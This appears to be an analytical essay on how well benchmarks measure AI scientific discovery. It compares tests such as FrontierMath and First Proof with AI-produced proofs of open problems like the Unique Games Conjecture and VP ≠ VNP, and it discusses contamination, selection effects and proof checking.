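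In ResearchBench, models have to propose scientific hypotheses. Liu, Tao and colleagues (2026) built a newer test of this kind in *IdeaScientist*, using machine-learning papers published from January 2026 onwards. From each paper they extracted the problem and the difficulty that earlier methods had not overcome. Agents received both, could search only older literature, and had to propose a solution. On 277 papers kept for testing, a small model trained on this task scored up to 5.9% higher for novelty and quality than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. However, the judge was another copy of the small model, and language models sometimes prefer writing like their own.

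Three newer benchmarks are each designed to remove some of the help a test gives. First Proof uses research questions whose answers mathematicians have found but not published. DBench-Bio takes new questions every month from the latest biology papers. TruthInsightBench gives agents data and a neutral goal, then scores how well they support whatever they find.

In the table, "done" means that the benchmark does the task for the model and "left" means that the model has to do it.

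| Benchmark | Choosing the question | Judging that an answer exists | Forming the concepts | Searching | Checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Done | Done | Partly done | Left | Left |
| PaperBench | Done | Done | Done | Partly done | Partly done |
| MLE-bench, RE-Bench | Done | Done | Partly done | Left | Partly done |
| ResearchBench, IdeaScientist | Done | Done | Partly done | Left | Not tested |
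| First Proof | Done | Done | Partly done | Left | Left |
| DBench-Bio | Done | Done | Partly done | Left | Not tested |
| TruthInsightBench | Partly done | Done | Partly done | Left | Left |

### Answers in the training data

Contamination is the presence of test answers, or text that gives them away, in a model's training data. Reddy and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, looked for signs of it in MMLU, a public multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects. For 13.8% of the 513 questions they sampled, a web search turned up much of the question's wording together with the correct answer. They also gave six models about 100 questions, both in their original form and reworded to refer to the main people or things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% on the originals to 54.5% on the reworded versions.

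Those seven points are a rough estimate of how much familiarity with the wording helped. GPT-4o, one of the six models, wrote the indirect versions and was the only one that did not do worse on them, so some of the other models' losses may come from wording that was harder to follow. In FIRE-Bench, agents had no consistent advantage on papers from before their knowledge cutoffs.

FrontierMath's problems are mostly private, but OpenAI paid for the benchmark and had access to 28 of the 48 problems then in Tier 4, with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the other 20. Over two runs, GPT-5 Pro solved 3 of the 28 problems OpenAI had (11%) and 5 of the 20 it didn't (25%). Contamination would produce the opposite pattern, but with so few problems the difference could be chance.

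GPT-6 Astra's score is stronger evidence. Epoch AI removed seven Tier 4 problems in June 2026, so at least 13 of the 20 held-out problems remain. GPT-6 Astra missed only one problem in total, so it must have solved at least 12 of those. Unless Epoch AI has since shared the held-out problems, OpenAI could not have trained the model on their solutions.

The same revision showed that a "known" answer can be wrong. According to Epoch AI, it corrected 12 Tier 4 problems and removed seven, for a total of 19 of the original 50. Wrong reference answers usually lower scores, because a model that gets the right answer is marked wrong.

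### Research questions with unpublished answers

The surest way to avoid contamination is to use answers that nobody has published. In February 2026, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues posted *First Proof*, a paper with ten questions that had come up in their own research. They had proved all ten, each in about five pages or less, and kept the proofs encrypted until 13 February. Most of the questions came from lemmas, smaller results that a mathematician needs on the way to a larger one.

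Anyone could try the questions with any system, so the outcome was hard to interpret. Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future* reports that Google and OpenAI solved eight questions at least partially and the public solved three. The Harvard Mathematics Department puts the total at "at least six". OpenAI said that for some problems, people had picked the best of a few attempts to submit.

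The organisers therefore ran the next round themselves. In *First Proof Second Batch*, Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) gave four systems 24 hours and no human help, and about thirty experts marked the anonymous solutions. Seven of the ten problems received a passing solution from at least one system.

In October 2026 they tested five systems on ten new problems. By the count in *From Solvers to Research* (2026), the results were:

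| System | Who built it | Problems passed |
|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team, using GPT-6 Astra and other companies' models | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team, using two OpenAI models | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic, using Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Independent team, using the open-weight model Kimi K3 | 0 |

*From Solvers to Research* warns against pooling the two rounds, because both the problems and the marking had changed. First Proof (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra's attempts at all ten problems cost $36, down from $117 for OpenAI's entry in June. ProofCouncil spent $1,888, so its two extra successes cost over $900 each.

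Even an unpublished answer may closely resemble published work. In the June round, three systems solved a problem in discrete geometry by adapting a proof that the problem's author had already published for a similar problem. Several solutions borrowed the author's phrasing, and even the labels, without citing the paper. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) follows the mathematician Terence Tao in treating contamination as a matter of degree. At one extreme, the model has seen the solution; towards the other, it recombines known techniques, as mathematicians do. First Proof rules out only the case where the model has seen the solution. The June round also had a case well towards the other end, where a system solved a problem about random processes by a route that differed from the human solution and impressed the referees.

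Each set of questions works only once. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports a later attempt at the June problems in which the researchers had to switch off web access because the solutions were already online.

In *Can Large Language Models Derive New Knowledge?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) deal with this by renewing the questions in their benchmark, DBench-Bio. They had a language model turn the abstracts of new biology papers into questions and answers, which produced 4,231 questions from December 2025 papers and 3,791 from January 2026 papers. A language model then scored other models' answers from 1 to 5.

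Models from late 2025 scored poorly on Yang and colleagues' test, although those that reasoned before answering got over 90% on an established biology test. Yang and colleagues conclude that knowing a subject does not ensure that a model can discover anything in it. They acknowledge that they mark only the final answer, so a model that reaches the right conclusion by invalid reasoning still scores highly.

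But the low scores also have another explanation. One question asks how the compound brusatol slows stomach cancer. The paper's answer is that brusatol breaks down a particular enzyme, while the model proposed several other mechanisms. Older papers may make all of these mechanisms plausible, and the researchers identified the right one by experiment, which the model could not do. On a question about the hormone melatonin, the model named two of the molecules in the official answer, but Yang and colleagues still listed the reply as a failure because it was too general.

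### Questions that contain part of the answer

The wording of the question about brusatol can also help the model, because it includes the fact that brusatol slows stomach cancer, which somebody first had to suspect and establish. Gick and Holyoak's students showed how much a small hint can help people, and a few cases suggest the same for AI systems.

*Solution of Laczkovich's Lipschitz mapping problem* (2026) gives an example. Its author asked GPT-6 Astra for lower bounds on a certain quantity (values it can never fall below). The model did not come up with the bound the author had found, but it could prove that bound when given the statement. The bound was also essential to formulating a further theorem, which the author then proved with the model's help.

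A benchmark based on this paper would most naturally test whether a model can prove the stated bound. GPT-6 Astra would pass, and its score would not reflect its earlier failure to come up with the bound itself.

In the other case, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Pharos, a system in which many AI agents work on one problem, found a new algebraic proof of a known theorem, the Hartshorne conjecture. Pharos took 19 hours and 57 minutes without human help. With hints from experts at the start, it found the same proof in 11 hours and 38 minutes, 42% less time. Along the way it established 273 facts, but only four appear in the final proof, so a reader doesn't have to work through the other 269.

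These are single runs, so another pair might differ by more or less. Hints are also not always enough. The mathematicians had first tried a version of GPT-6 Astra in an ordinary chat window, and it failed even after many rounds of guidance.

TruthInsightBench tries to avoid giving hints. It gives agents the data behind 40 published studies and only a neutral goal, without the studies' conclusions or methods. A language model then scores the agents' claims on 29 points, including whether the agents tested other explanations. Agents can get credit for a well-supported finding that the original study missed, or for showing that an effect is absent.

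Four agents, all running the same model, scored between 58.4 and 60.3 out of 100. They got 35 or 36 of the 45 points for evidence that others could trace and verify, but only about 2 of 15 for testing alternative explanations with controls, and almost none of the 10 for confirming a result on separate data. The agents were therefore weak at checking their results, and without those checks a researcher cannot tell a discovery from an accident of the data. These scores may not apply to other models. The paper also acknowledges that the model may have seen the original studies in training, since they date from 2018 to 2024, so it claims that its procedure is blind, not that the test is free of contamination.

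### The promise of a solution

All of these benchmarks guarantee that the model has something to find. FrontierMath's instructions even state what type of answer to give. First Proof's organisers announced that the October problems had solutions of at most twelve pages. TruthInsightBench hides the findings, but its makers included a study only after confirming that they could recover at least two of the study's main results from the data.

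Suppose, for example, that each attempt at a solvable problem has a 1% chance of success, and a researcher has failed 100 times. If the researcher started with even odds that a solution existed, the chance that one exists is now about 27%, and it may be sensible to work on something else. If the organisers have said that a solution exists, the failures don't make its existence any less likely, and the researcher still has good reason to keep trying.

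The promise that a solution exists probably helps most on the hardest problems, where even a capable solver fails many times before succeeding. But the benchmarks don't measure how much it helps, because they have no comparison group of models that attempt the same problems without that promise.

In October, First Proof deducted marks for wrong answers, so that a system would score better by submitting nothing than by submitting a bad proof. Siege left several problems unanswered. This scoring rewards a system for recognising that its own proof has failed, which is part of checking, but it does not test whether the system can recognise that a problem has no solution.

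### Which questions get into a test

A question can enter one of these mathematics benchmarks only if someone has solved it and its answers can be marked. FrontierMath also requires the answer to be a number or a formula, so that a program can mark it. First Proof accepts proofs, but they must be short. It reports that most of its questions came from larger works whose main results were beyond the AI systems of the time, and that identifying which lemma would be useful takes considerable effort.

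Their example of what such questions leave out is the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes that Grigori Perelman proved in the early 2000s. Before he could, William Thurston had to develop a new way of thinking about geometric objects, and Richard Hamilton had to invent a process that describes how they change. A test that started from these ideas would cover only the last stage of the work.

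GPT-6 Astra, which nearly completed FrontierMath's Tier 4, resolved 3% of 68 open problems in Adamczewski and Bloom's test. That difference overstates the effect of selection, because open problems are also a selected group, the ones people have tried and failed to solve. A typical research question may be easier than those and harder than a FrontierMath problem.

Selection can also push scores down. Before the June round of First Proof, the contributors tried their problems on several current models. They kept ten problems, none of which the models had solved, and dropped two others because the answers followed too easily from published work. The score of seven out of ten is therefore for problems that slightly weaker systems had already failed to solve, and it doesn't measure the share of all mathematicians' lemmas that AI could prove in June.

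### Wolf's objection to exams

Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, thinks tests like FrontierMath reward the wrong ability. In his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI model*, he recalls being a straight-A student who could predict what would be on an exam, but turning out to be a mediocre researcher. He could not invent anything that wasn't already in a book, and found it hard to question what he had learned. He suspected that being good at school was part of the reason.

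Wolf argues that exams test whether someone can answer questions that other people have already answered, while great advances come from asking new questions and doubting accepted ideas, as Copernicus did. Training a model to do well on exams would therefore produce an obedient student, which he calls "yes-men on servers". Wolf describes move 37, a surprising and brilliant move that AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, as a straight-A student's answer to a question set by the rules of Go, and says the equivalent of Einstein's achievement would be to invent the game.

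Wolf also claimed that language models had not yet generated new knowledge by connecting unrelated facts. That claim is now out of date, because AI systems solved open problems in 2026. Those solutions weaken his main argument less, because he expected AI to produce proofs more elegant than those of the best mathematicians and said in advance that he would not count them as paradigm shifts.

The essay is weak evidence about people. It rests on Wolf's own career and a few famous scientists who struggled at school, while Agarwal and Gaule's much larger study found that olympiad medallists went on to do more research than other mathematicians with the same degree. History also only partly supports the essay. Kepler and Einstein chose questions that few others thought worth asking, but Krebs made an important discovery by answering an old one.

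Wolf's criticism of what the tests omit is stronger, because almost every benchmark in the table above gives the model a question instead of having it choose one. He suggested measuring whether a model challenges its training data or asks questions that open up new research, but admitted that he didn't quite know how. In June 2026, the First Proof organisers wrote that they also had no concrete proposals for testing whether AI can produce interesting conjectures or useful definitions.

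### The case for testing on known answers

Known answers make tests much easier to mark. A program can mark FrontierMath immediately, whereas thirty experts spent two days together marking the October round of First Proof. Even those experts had a correct human proof available for every problem, which referees of new research don't have.

Fixed tasks also allow fair comparisons. When a company announces that its model has solved an open problem, it seldom mentions how many others the model tried. Adamczewski and Bloom describe such successes as a numerator without a denominator. A benchmark gives every system the same problems and counts every failure.

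Low scores are informative too, because a system that cannot prove a short lemma when given the exact statement and told that a proof exists is unlikely to prove a harder result without either. First Proof's reviewers found major errors in every solution that Humanize submitted, which is good evidence against relying on Humanize for new mathematics.

Such a conclusion applies to a particular system on a particular budget. ProofCouncil and MerLean both used GPT-6 Astra, but one passed nine problems and the other passed four, which is fewer than GPT-6 Astra passed alone. The conclusion can also go out of date within a year, as GPT-5 Pro's 13% on Tier 4 did.

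High scores are harder to interpret, partly because questions that a program can mark are also easy to use for reinforcement learning. Tier 4 scores are already so close to the maximum that they can barely show whether the next model is better. First Proof has so far stayed difficult for models by allowing longer solutions, from about five pages in February to eight in June and twelve in October.

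## How AI systems fare on problems nobody had solved

In October 2025 Kevin Weil, then a vice-president of OpenAI, announced on X that GPT-5 had found solutions to problems left open by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. GPT-5 had only located solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post after a backlash described in eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*.

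A problem listed as open may already have been solved without the list's keeper knowing. Erdős spread his problems over more than 1,000 papers, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom began collecting them on a website in 2023, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). Between January 2024 and August 2025, 111 of them changed from open to solved, some because someone had found a proof that was years old.

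The same thing happened to two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price. On Christmas morning 2025 they posted an AI-written proof of Problem 333, which they believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved by itself. A few hours later, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. In January 2026 a team led by Google DeepMind reported that it had worked through 700 problems marked open with the company's Gemini model. It had solutions to 13, but nine were old solutions that people had forgotten.

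Finding a forgotten proof can save mathematicians a lot of work. But it is a way of learning a known result, so it provides little evidence about whether a model can discover a new one.

### The first new solutions

By 4 January 2026, Barreto and Price had used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve Problem 728, a divisibility problem, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. They had noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it a problem was unsolved, so they worded their prompts to make problems seem easier than they were. In effect, they led the model to expect that a solution existed, as it could with a benchmark problem, without knowing whether one did. They thought this helped, but they were not relying on a controlled comparison.

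The first AI solution that mathematicians considered important came on 20 May 2026. Erdős had conjectured in 1946 that, among n points in the plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows more slowly than n raised to any fixed power above 1. An internal OpenAI model disproved this by finding arrangements with more such pairs than the conjecture allows, using tools from a distant field, algebraic number theory. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, wrote that he would have recommended the paper to a leading journal "without any hesitation". Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto, quoted in Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet*, called it the only interesting result that AI had produced autonomously up to then.

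In remarks quoted in Live in the Future, Bloom said that to find the counterexample, a person would have had to spend serious time on the problem, try to disprove a conjecture most experts believed, think of moving Erdős's construction into more general number systems, and know enough advanced theory to carry this out. He credited the model with "superhuman levels of patience" and familiarity with a vast range of techniques. The model did more than search, because trying for a disproof is part of judging what kind of answer exists, and moving the construction is part of forming the concepts. People improved the result within weeks, and four mathematicians used related techniques to disprove a version of another Erdős conjecture.

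On 1 August OpenAI announced ten more results, from an internal version of its Astra model. According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, the tokens needed to find all ten solutions would have cost about $2,000. People then used the same model to write the papers, and the model translated each argument into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) passed on an unconfirmed rumour that OpenAI had tried about 500 problems to get these ten.

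### One problem in eleven

OpenAI released 722 manuscripts on 6 October 2026. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), OpenAI said it had given an internal model about 4,000 problems and sorted the solutions and partial results into 372 groups. The number of groups is about 9% of the number of problems. Most of the results came from a single prompt to a single AI agent, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026).

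The table compares this release with other attempts for which the number of problems is known. FrontierMath Erdős is Adamczewski and Bloom's set of open problems.

| Attempt | Problems tried | New results | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, January 2026 | 700 | 4 | 0.6% |
| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra on FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | 2 | 3% |
| OpenAI's internal model, October 2026 | about 4,000 | 372 | 9% |

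These shares don't form a trend line, because the lists differ and OpenAI's figure includes partial progress. Lists of open problems also get harder over time, since each success removes one of the easier problems.

Counting failed attempts raises the time and money spent on each success. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average October result at the equivalent of about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive service. If each failed attempt took as long, the whole run took about 12,000 hours, or 32 hours per result. In May, DeepMind's team reported a cost of a few hundred dollars per problem. If this means per problem attempted, and the figure was $300, each of the nine solutions cost nearly $12,000.

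The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow thought that, if the October proofs held up, his field had made more progress in a day than in the previous thirty years. But he also pointed out in *Open No More* (Fortnow, 2026) that the model had failed on over 90% of the problems and that none of the results brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

### Why 9% and 97.6% don't measure the gap

GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on FrontierMath's hardest tier. The gap between this score and OpenAI's 9% doesn't necessarily mean that a model is about eleven times better at known results than at unknown ones.

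The benchmark problems and the open problems differ too much in difficulty for the two scores to show whether AI does worse on a problem because nobody has solved it. The scores also come from different models. Suppose a model can solve any problem that would take a good specialist up to a month, and nothing harder. It scores 100% on a benchmark of problems that take specialists a few days. On a list of open problems, 9% of which a specialist could solve within a month, it scores 9%. This model's score drops only because of how problems are selected for each list, and whether anybody has solved them before makes no difference.

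A fair comparison would keep the problems and the model the same and change only the help. It could work like this:

1. Specialists collect 100 open problems and write down how hard they expect each to be, before hindsight can affect their judgement.
2. The testers store a copy of a current model and wait until people or other systems have solved some of the problems.
3. For each solved problem, one copy of the stored model gets only the statement. Another also hears that a solution exists, and a third gets an outline of it.
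4. A fourth copy gets the full proof and has to prove a variation on the theorem, which shows whether it has learned the result or can only repeat it.

The difference in performance between the copy with only the statement and the copy with the full proof would measure the gap, though the testers would also have to give the variation to a copy without the proof, in case the variation was easier than the original. The conditions in between would show how much each kind of help contributes. If 40 problems were solved and each of the four copies made ten attempts per problem, the test would need 1,600 attempts, far fewer than OpenAI made in October.

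First Proof's unpublished research questions are a step toward testing AI systems on problems nobody had solved. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least two questions in the first batch had been open for years before their authors solved them, which places those two between benchmark problems and open ones.

### The Unique Games Conjecture

The October manuscripts included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which Subhash Khot posed in 2002. A unique game is a colouring puzzle in which each rule links two objects, and the colour of either one determines the only colour the rule allows for the other. If some colouring obeys every rule, a player can easily find one by trying each colour on one object and following the rules from there. The conjecture is that, with enough colours, finding a colouring that obeys even 1% of the rules is NP-hard in puzzles where the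 best colouring obeys, say, 99%.

Many other results depended on the conjecture. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that if the conjecture is true, then for a wide range of optimisation problems it is NP-hard to get even slightly closer to the best answer than a standard method does.

Aaronson quotes the reaction of his wife, Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had spent years working towards a proof. Proofs in this area usually involve writing a puzzle's solution in a redundant code, so that checking a few places at random exposes a false solution. Moshkovitz wrote that the model had invented "a completely new bizarre code", unlike either of the two that researchers normally use. She thought there might still be a more natural proof.

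Xie (2026) reached a similar verdict in *What the Machine Invented*. Xie had AI systems read 38 of the 372 groups of results, pick out the main devices in each proof and search the literature for precedents. They found none for this code and rated it "new". But the model had designed the code to let an existing theorem about related puzzles apply unchanged, so part of the conceptual work had already been published.

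Human experts were also making progress. On 11 September Dor Minzer of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a leading expert on the Unique Games conjecture, began receiving messages about a rumour that OpenAI had a proof. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists then rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. Even a rumour can hint that a proof is within reach.

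### Permanents and determinants

On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of a conjecture Leslie Valiant made in 1979. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square table of numbers. For a table with a and b in the top row and c and d below, the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. For a table with 20 rows, each is a sum of 2.4 × 10^18 products. The minus signs in the determinant allow a shortcut that takes only a few thousand operations. Valiant conjectured that the permanent has no such shortcut, meaning that the number of additions and multiplications it needs grows faster than any fixed power of the number of rows. Complexity theorists write this as VP ≠ VNP and regard it as an easier problem to try before P versus NP.

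Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, gives the bounds each company reached. In Anthropic's proof, computing the permanent of a matrix with n rows takes at least n raised to a power that grows like the cube root of the logarithm of n. In OpenAI's, the power grows like the fourth root. Leaving out constant factors, Anthropic's power is about 1.9 for a thousand rows, 2.4 for a million and 3.0 for a trillion. It rises very slowly but without limit, so no fixed power is enough, which settles the conjecture. The best known method takes about 2^n operations, or 10^301 for a thousand rows, so the number of operations actually needed remains uncertain over an enormous range.

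*Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture* (Faisal, 2026) reports that an internal Claude model found Anthropic's proof, wrote the 70-page paper and produced about 73,000 lines of Lean, while the company's researchers helped with the presentation. Another AI company announced a proof the same day, and *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) reports that the two proofs share some ideas but differ at key steps. 张 also cites Tom Gur of the University of Cambridge, who considered the advance far beyond mathematicians' earlier techniques, and Varun Kanade of the University of Oxford, who thought P versus NP would still need new methods.

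The table shows who did each of the discoverer's five tasks for the two results.

| Task | Unique Games Conjecture | VP ≠ VNP |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | People | People |
| Judging that an answer exists | Model (experts disagreed about whether it was true) | Shared (most experts believed it) |
| Forming the concepts | Shared | Shared |
| Searching | Model | Model |
| Checking | Lean | Lean |

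The division of work was similar for a conjecture about quantum computers by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis. Turturean (2026) states in *A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* that he defined the scope of the problem and built the software in which the AI agents worked. The agents, all copies of an unreleased Anthropic model, searched for existing ideas, proposed and tested new ones, and supervised one another.

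### How new the ideas were

Both proofs are evidence against the view that AI systems can only recombine what people have written, unless "recombine" has a very broad meaning. But new theories that open up a field are harder to find in the 2026 results. Xie's AI readers often found established methods used in unfamiliar settings. For example, a proof about Thompson's group, an algebraic object, used a 1983 theorem about certain maps. They found nothing comparable to the largest theories of twentieth-century mathematics. They also found several constructions that closely resembled earlier work the manuscripts did not cite. These judgements are provisional, since they come from AI systems and cover only 38 prominent problems.

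Fortnow still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own. But in *Another Step Towards Optiland*, Fortnow (2026) admits that as recently as 2022 he did not imagine that AI would be finding proofs for him within five years, and that he has given up predicting what it will prove next.

People chose the question in all these cases. Gangloff observes in *What makes a theorem interesting?* (2026) that AI systems pursued fixed objectives within an existing framework, while mathematicians also decide which questions and definitions are worth having. The mathematician Sébastien Bubeck told The Washington Post (2026) that he tries to solve a problem as part of a wider programme, and that "these models don't have broader agendas".

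Part of this judgement may be possible to learn. Gangloff gave a language model the statements of theorems from a large library of formal mathematics, without their names or proofs, and asked how significant each would seem to mathematicians. The model rated a theorem that the library's contributors had listed as a main result above one they hadn't in 76% of pairs (guessing would give 50%). But people had already thought of and proved all of these statements, and choosing among finished theorems is easier than thinking of a question whose answer will matter.

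### Results without a readable account

Historically, the discoverer of a theorem understood it first and then explained it to others. In October 2026, hundreds of proofs appeared that hardly anybody understood. Aaronson wrote the day after they appeared that the race to understand them had just begun. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she needed AI help to read it. When she asked Astra what one part of the construction achieved, it assembled the answer from statements scattered through the paper.

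Lean can verify an AI-generated proof even when nobody understands why the theorem is true. Some of the manuscripts run to 170 pages or more, so reading a result saves less time than usual compared with discovering it, until someone writes a better account. Wouter van Doorn, who works on Erdős problems in his spare time, says his final proofs are simpler and more general than the ones he gets from ChatGPT. Mathematicians also wrote a streamlined version of the unit distance proof. OpenAI has promised better exposition in future releases.

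### How a checker turns rare success into discovery

A model that usually fails can still make discoveries if its correct answers can be reliably identified. Suppose each attempt at a problem has an independent 1% chance of being right. The chance that 300 attempts all fail is 0.99^300, or 4.9%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 95%. If each attempt takes three hours, all 300 take 900 hours of computing, but they can finish in an afternoon if they run in parallel.

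On average, three of the 300 attempts are right and 297 are wrong, and someone has to tell them apart. The table shows how much the outcome depends on the checker, assuming it passes every correct attempt and some of the wrong ones.

| Share of wrong attempts that pass | Wrong attempts that pass | Chance that a passed attempt is right |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 9% |
| 5% | 15 | 17% |
| 1% | 3 | 50% |
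| 0.01% | 0.03 | 99% |

A proof checker such as Lean belongs at the bottom of the table or below it. The main remaining risk is that the formal statement differs from the one mathematicians had in mind. Xie recorded a formal proof of the main theorem for 19 of the 38 groups.

A counterexample can be even easier to check. The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that take several numbers and return equally many, using only polynomials. Tao (2026) explains in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* that a quantity called the Jacobian determinant shows whether such a map can be undone near each point. The conjecture was that if this determinant is the same non-zero number everywhere, another polynomial map can undo the entire map. In 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude Fable found a map for which this fails. Anyone with the formulas can confirm that the determinant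 is a non-zero constant and that two different inputs give the same output, which makes the map impossible to undo.

Researchers can also set up a problem so that the result is easy to check. Google Research's *AI as a research partner* describes proofs that depend on one finite structure, such as a particular network of points and lines. The company's AlphaEvolve system searches for a better structure while the rest of the proof stays the same, so only the new structure needs checking.

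Without a formal proof, checking is slower and less reliable. Price asks a fresh copy of the chatbot to criticise each solution and repeats this until the result looks sound. He doesn't know enough mathematics to verify it himself, so he and Barreto look for a mathematician willing to read it. Bloom says people now post AI-written papers of 100 to 200 pages that no human has read or will ever read.

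The 95% figure also depends on each attempt having an independent chance of success. A model with an average success rate of 1% over 100 problems might have a 1% chance on every problem, in which case 300 attempts at each would solve about 95 of them. Or it might always solve one problem and never the other 99, so repetition would add nothing. OpenAI's 9%, which came from mostly single prompts, therefore doesn't show how many of the remaining problems more attempts would solve.

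### Where discovery has sped up

Famous solutions show what AI systems can do at their best, but not whether people and machines together are making discoveries faster. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) looked for changes in the rate of discovery since January. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that some mistakes probably remain.

The clearest rise was in reports of software security flaws. The last column of the table compares the 2026 count, scaled to a full year, with the 2025 count.

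| Software | Flaws in 2025 | Flaws in 2026, up to | Yearly rate compared with 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenSSL (encryption) | 6 | 39 (5 August) | 10.9 times |
| cURL (data transfer) | 9 | 36 (24 June) | 8.3 times |
| Firefox (web browser) | 210 | 342 (4 August) | 2.8 times |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 (11 August) | 2.5 times |

Reports credit AI for at least 18 of the OpenSSL flaws and 15 of the cURL flaws, but for only 11% of those in Firefox and about 1% of Microsoft's. Many of the new findings may matter little. Twelve of the 15 AI-credited cURL flaws had the lowest severity rating, compared with ten of the other 21. The number of published flaws was 45% higher in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, while the number that attackers were known to have used was 10% higher.

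Mathematics had probably sped up too, but METR found this harder to measure. The number of combinatorics papers posted each month on the main preprint server rose from 377 in January to 743 in July, but more papers don't necessarily mean more discoveries. AI helped solve three problems, including the Jacobian conjecture, from well-known lists made before 2026. But AI had solved none of the 78 problems on a list in computational geometry.

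METR looked at seven long-running optimisation records, including the time needed to train a small language model, the strength of a chess program and the efficiency of multiplying large tables of numbers. AI had contributed to two of them, but progress had not clearly accelerated on any of them.

Some of this was out of date within months. METR counted one of the seven Millennium Prize problems as solved, by a human. Since then, AI systems have settled the Navier–Stokes problem, about the flow of fluids, and proved the Riemann hypothesis. One of the seven optimisation records, for matrix multiplication, has also fallen sharply. The work needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows as a power of n, and all the improvements after 2010 had together lowered the best proved power by 0.0024, to 2.3713. One of OpenAI's October proofs lowered it to 2.25, a reduction about fifty times as large. But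 the proof provides no practical method, so it won't yet make any computer faster.

METR suggests four possible reasons for the differences between fields:

- People may simply have spent more on AI searches for security flaws. Anthropic, for example, promised up to $100 million in credits for finding and fixing them.
- AI systems may be better suited to some fields, either because of how developers train them or because of the problems themselves.
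- Companies may keep some discoveries secret, especially improvements to AI. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 managed a training process which made its models generate text over 15% more efficiently.
- The data may be worse in some fields. For Erdős problems, METR had to guess when people found a solution from the year of the paper, and it can't explain a rise that began in 2024.

Ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. Timing a program is as good a check on a speedup as a working attack is on a security flaw, yet METR found acceleration only in the discovery of flaws. The number of targets may also matter. Large programs contain many separate flaws, and finding one doesn't make the others harder to find. A speed record is a single target that people have already spent years improving on, and each improvement makes the next one harder.

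METR also warns that simple prompts can hide human expertise. Jarred Sumner, an Anthropic employee who is not a mathematician, obtained a result on the Riemann hypothesis by asking Claude to "take a real stab" at it. But people had picked the problem and trained the model, and experts may have to verify the output.

### When the checker is a laboratory

In experimental science, testing an idea can take weeks and cost far more than thinking of it. In 2025, the research organisation FutureHouse presented Robin, an AI system that proposed treating dry macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness, with ripasudil, a drug that doctors already use for another eye disease. Robin also planned the experiments, which people carried out, and analysed the data. The drug had the intended effect on cells in a dish. Finding out whether it helps patients requires clinical trials, which take years.

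Laboratory work can go faster when a machine can run an experiment and score it. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported connecting GPT-5 to an automated laboratory that makes proteins outside living cells. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures of ingredients in six rounds and cut the cost of the protein by 40%. The task resembled tuning a program for speed, because people had chosen the goal and each test produced a numerical score. But the model could learn from new results only between rounds, whereas a model writing a program can run it and get a result within seconds.

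Ideas that seem good may also fail when people carry them out. Si, Hashimoto and Yang tested this with research ideas about language models in *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025). In an earlier study, experts had rated ideas from an AI system as more novel than those of human researchers. For the new study, 43 researchers each received an idea at random, from either a person or the AI system, and spent over 100 hours carrying it out. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then rated the finished projects. Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas. The AI system's ideas no longer had a lead, and on many measures the human ideas scored higher.

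The AI ideas came from a 2024 model, and 43 projects is a small sample, so the result may not hold for current systems. It still shows a weakness in tests such as IdeaScientist, which score a proposal without anyone carrying it out.

Making repeated attempts is much less practical in a laboratory than in mathematics. If one hypothesis in a hundred is true and each takes two weeks to test, a team that tests 300 of them one after another needs more than eleven years. By the usual statistical standard, 5% of false hypotheses also pass, so even if the test never misses a true one, only about 17% of the hypotheses that pass are true. Better hypotheses matter more here than in mathematics. A model that could reliably include a true one in its first ten suggestions would shorten the search from more than eleven years to about five months.

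## What the gap implies for forecasting automated discovery

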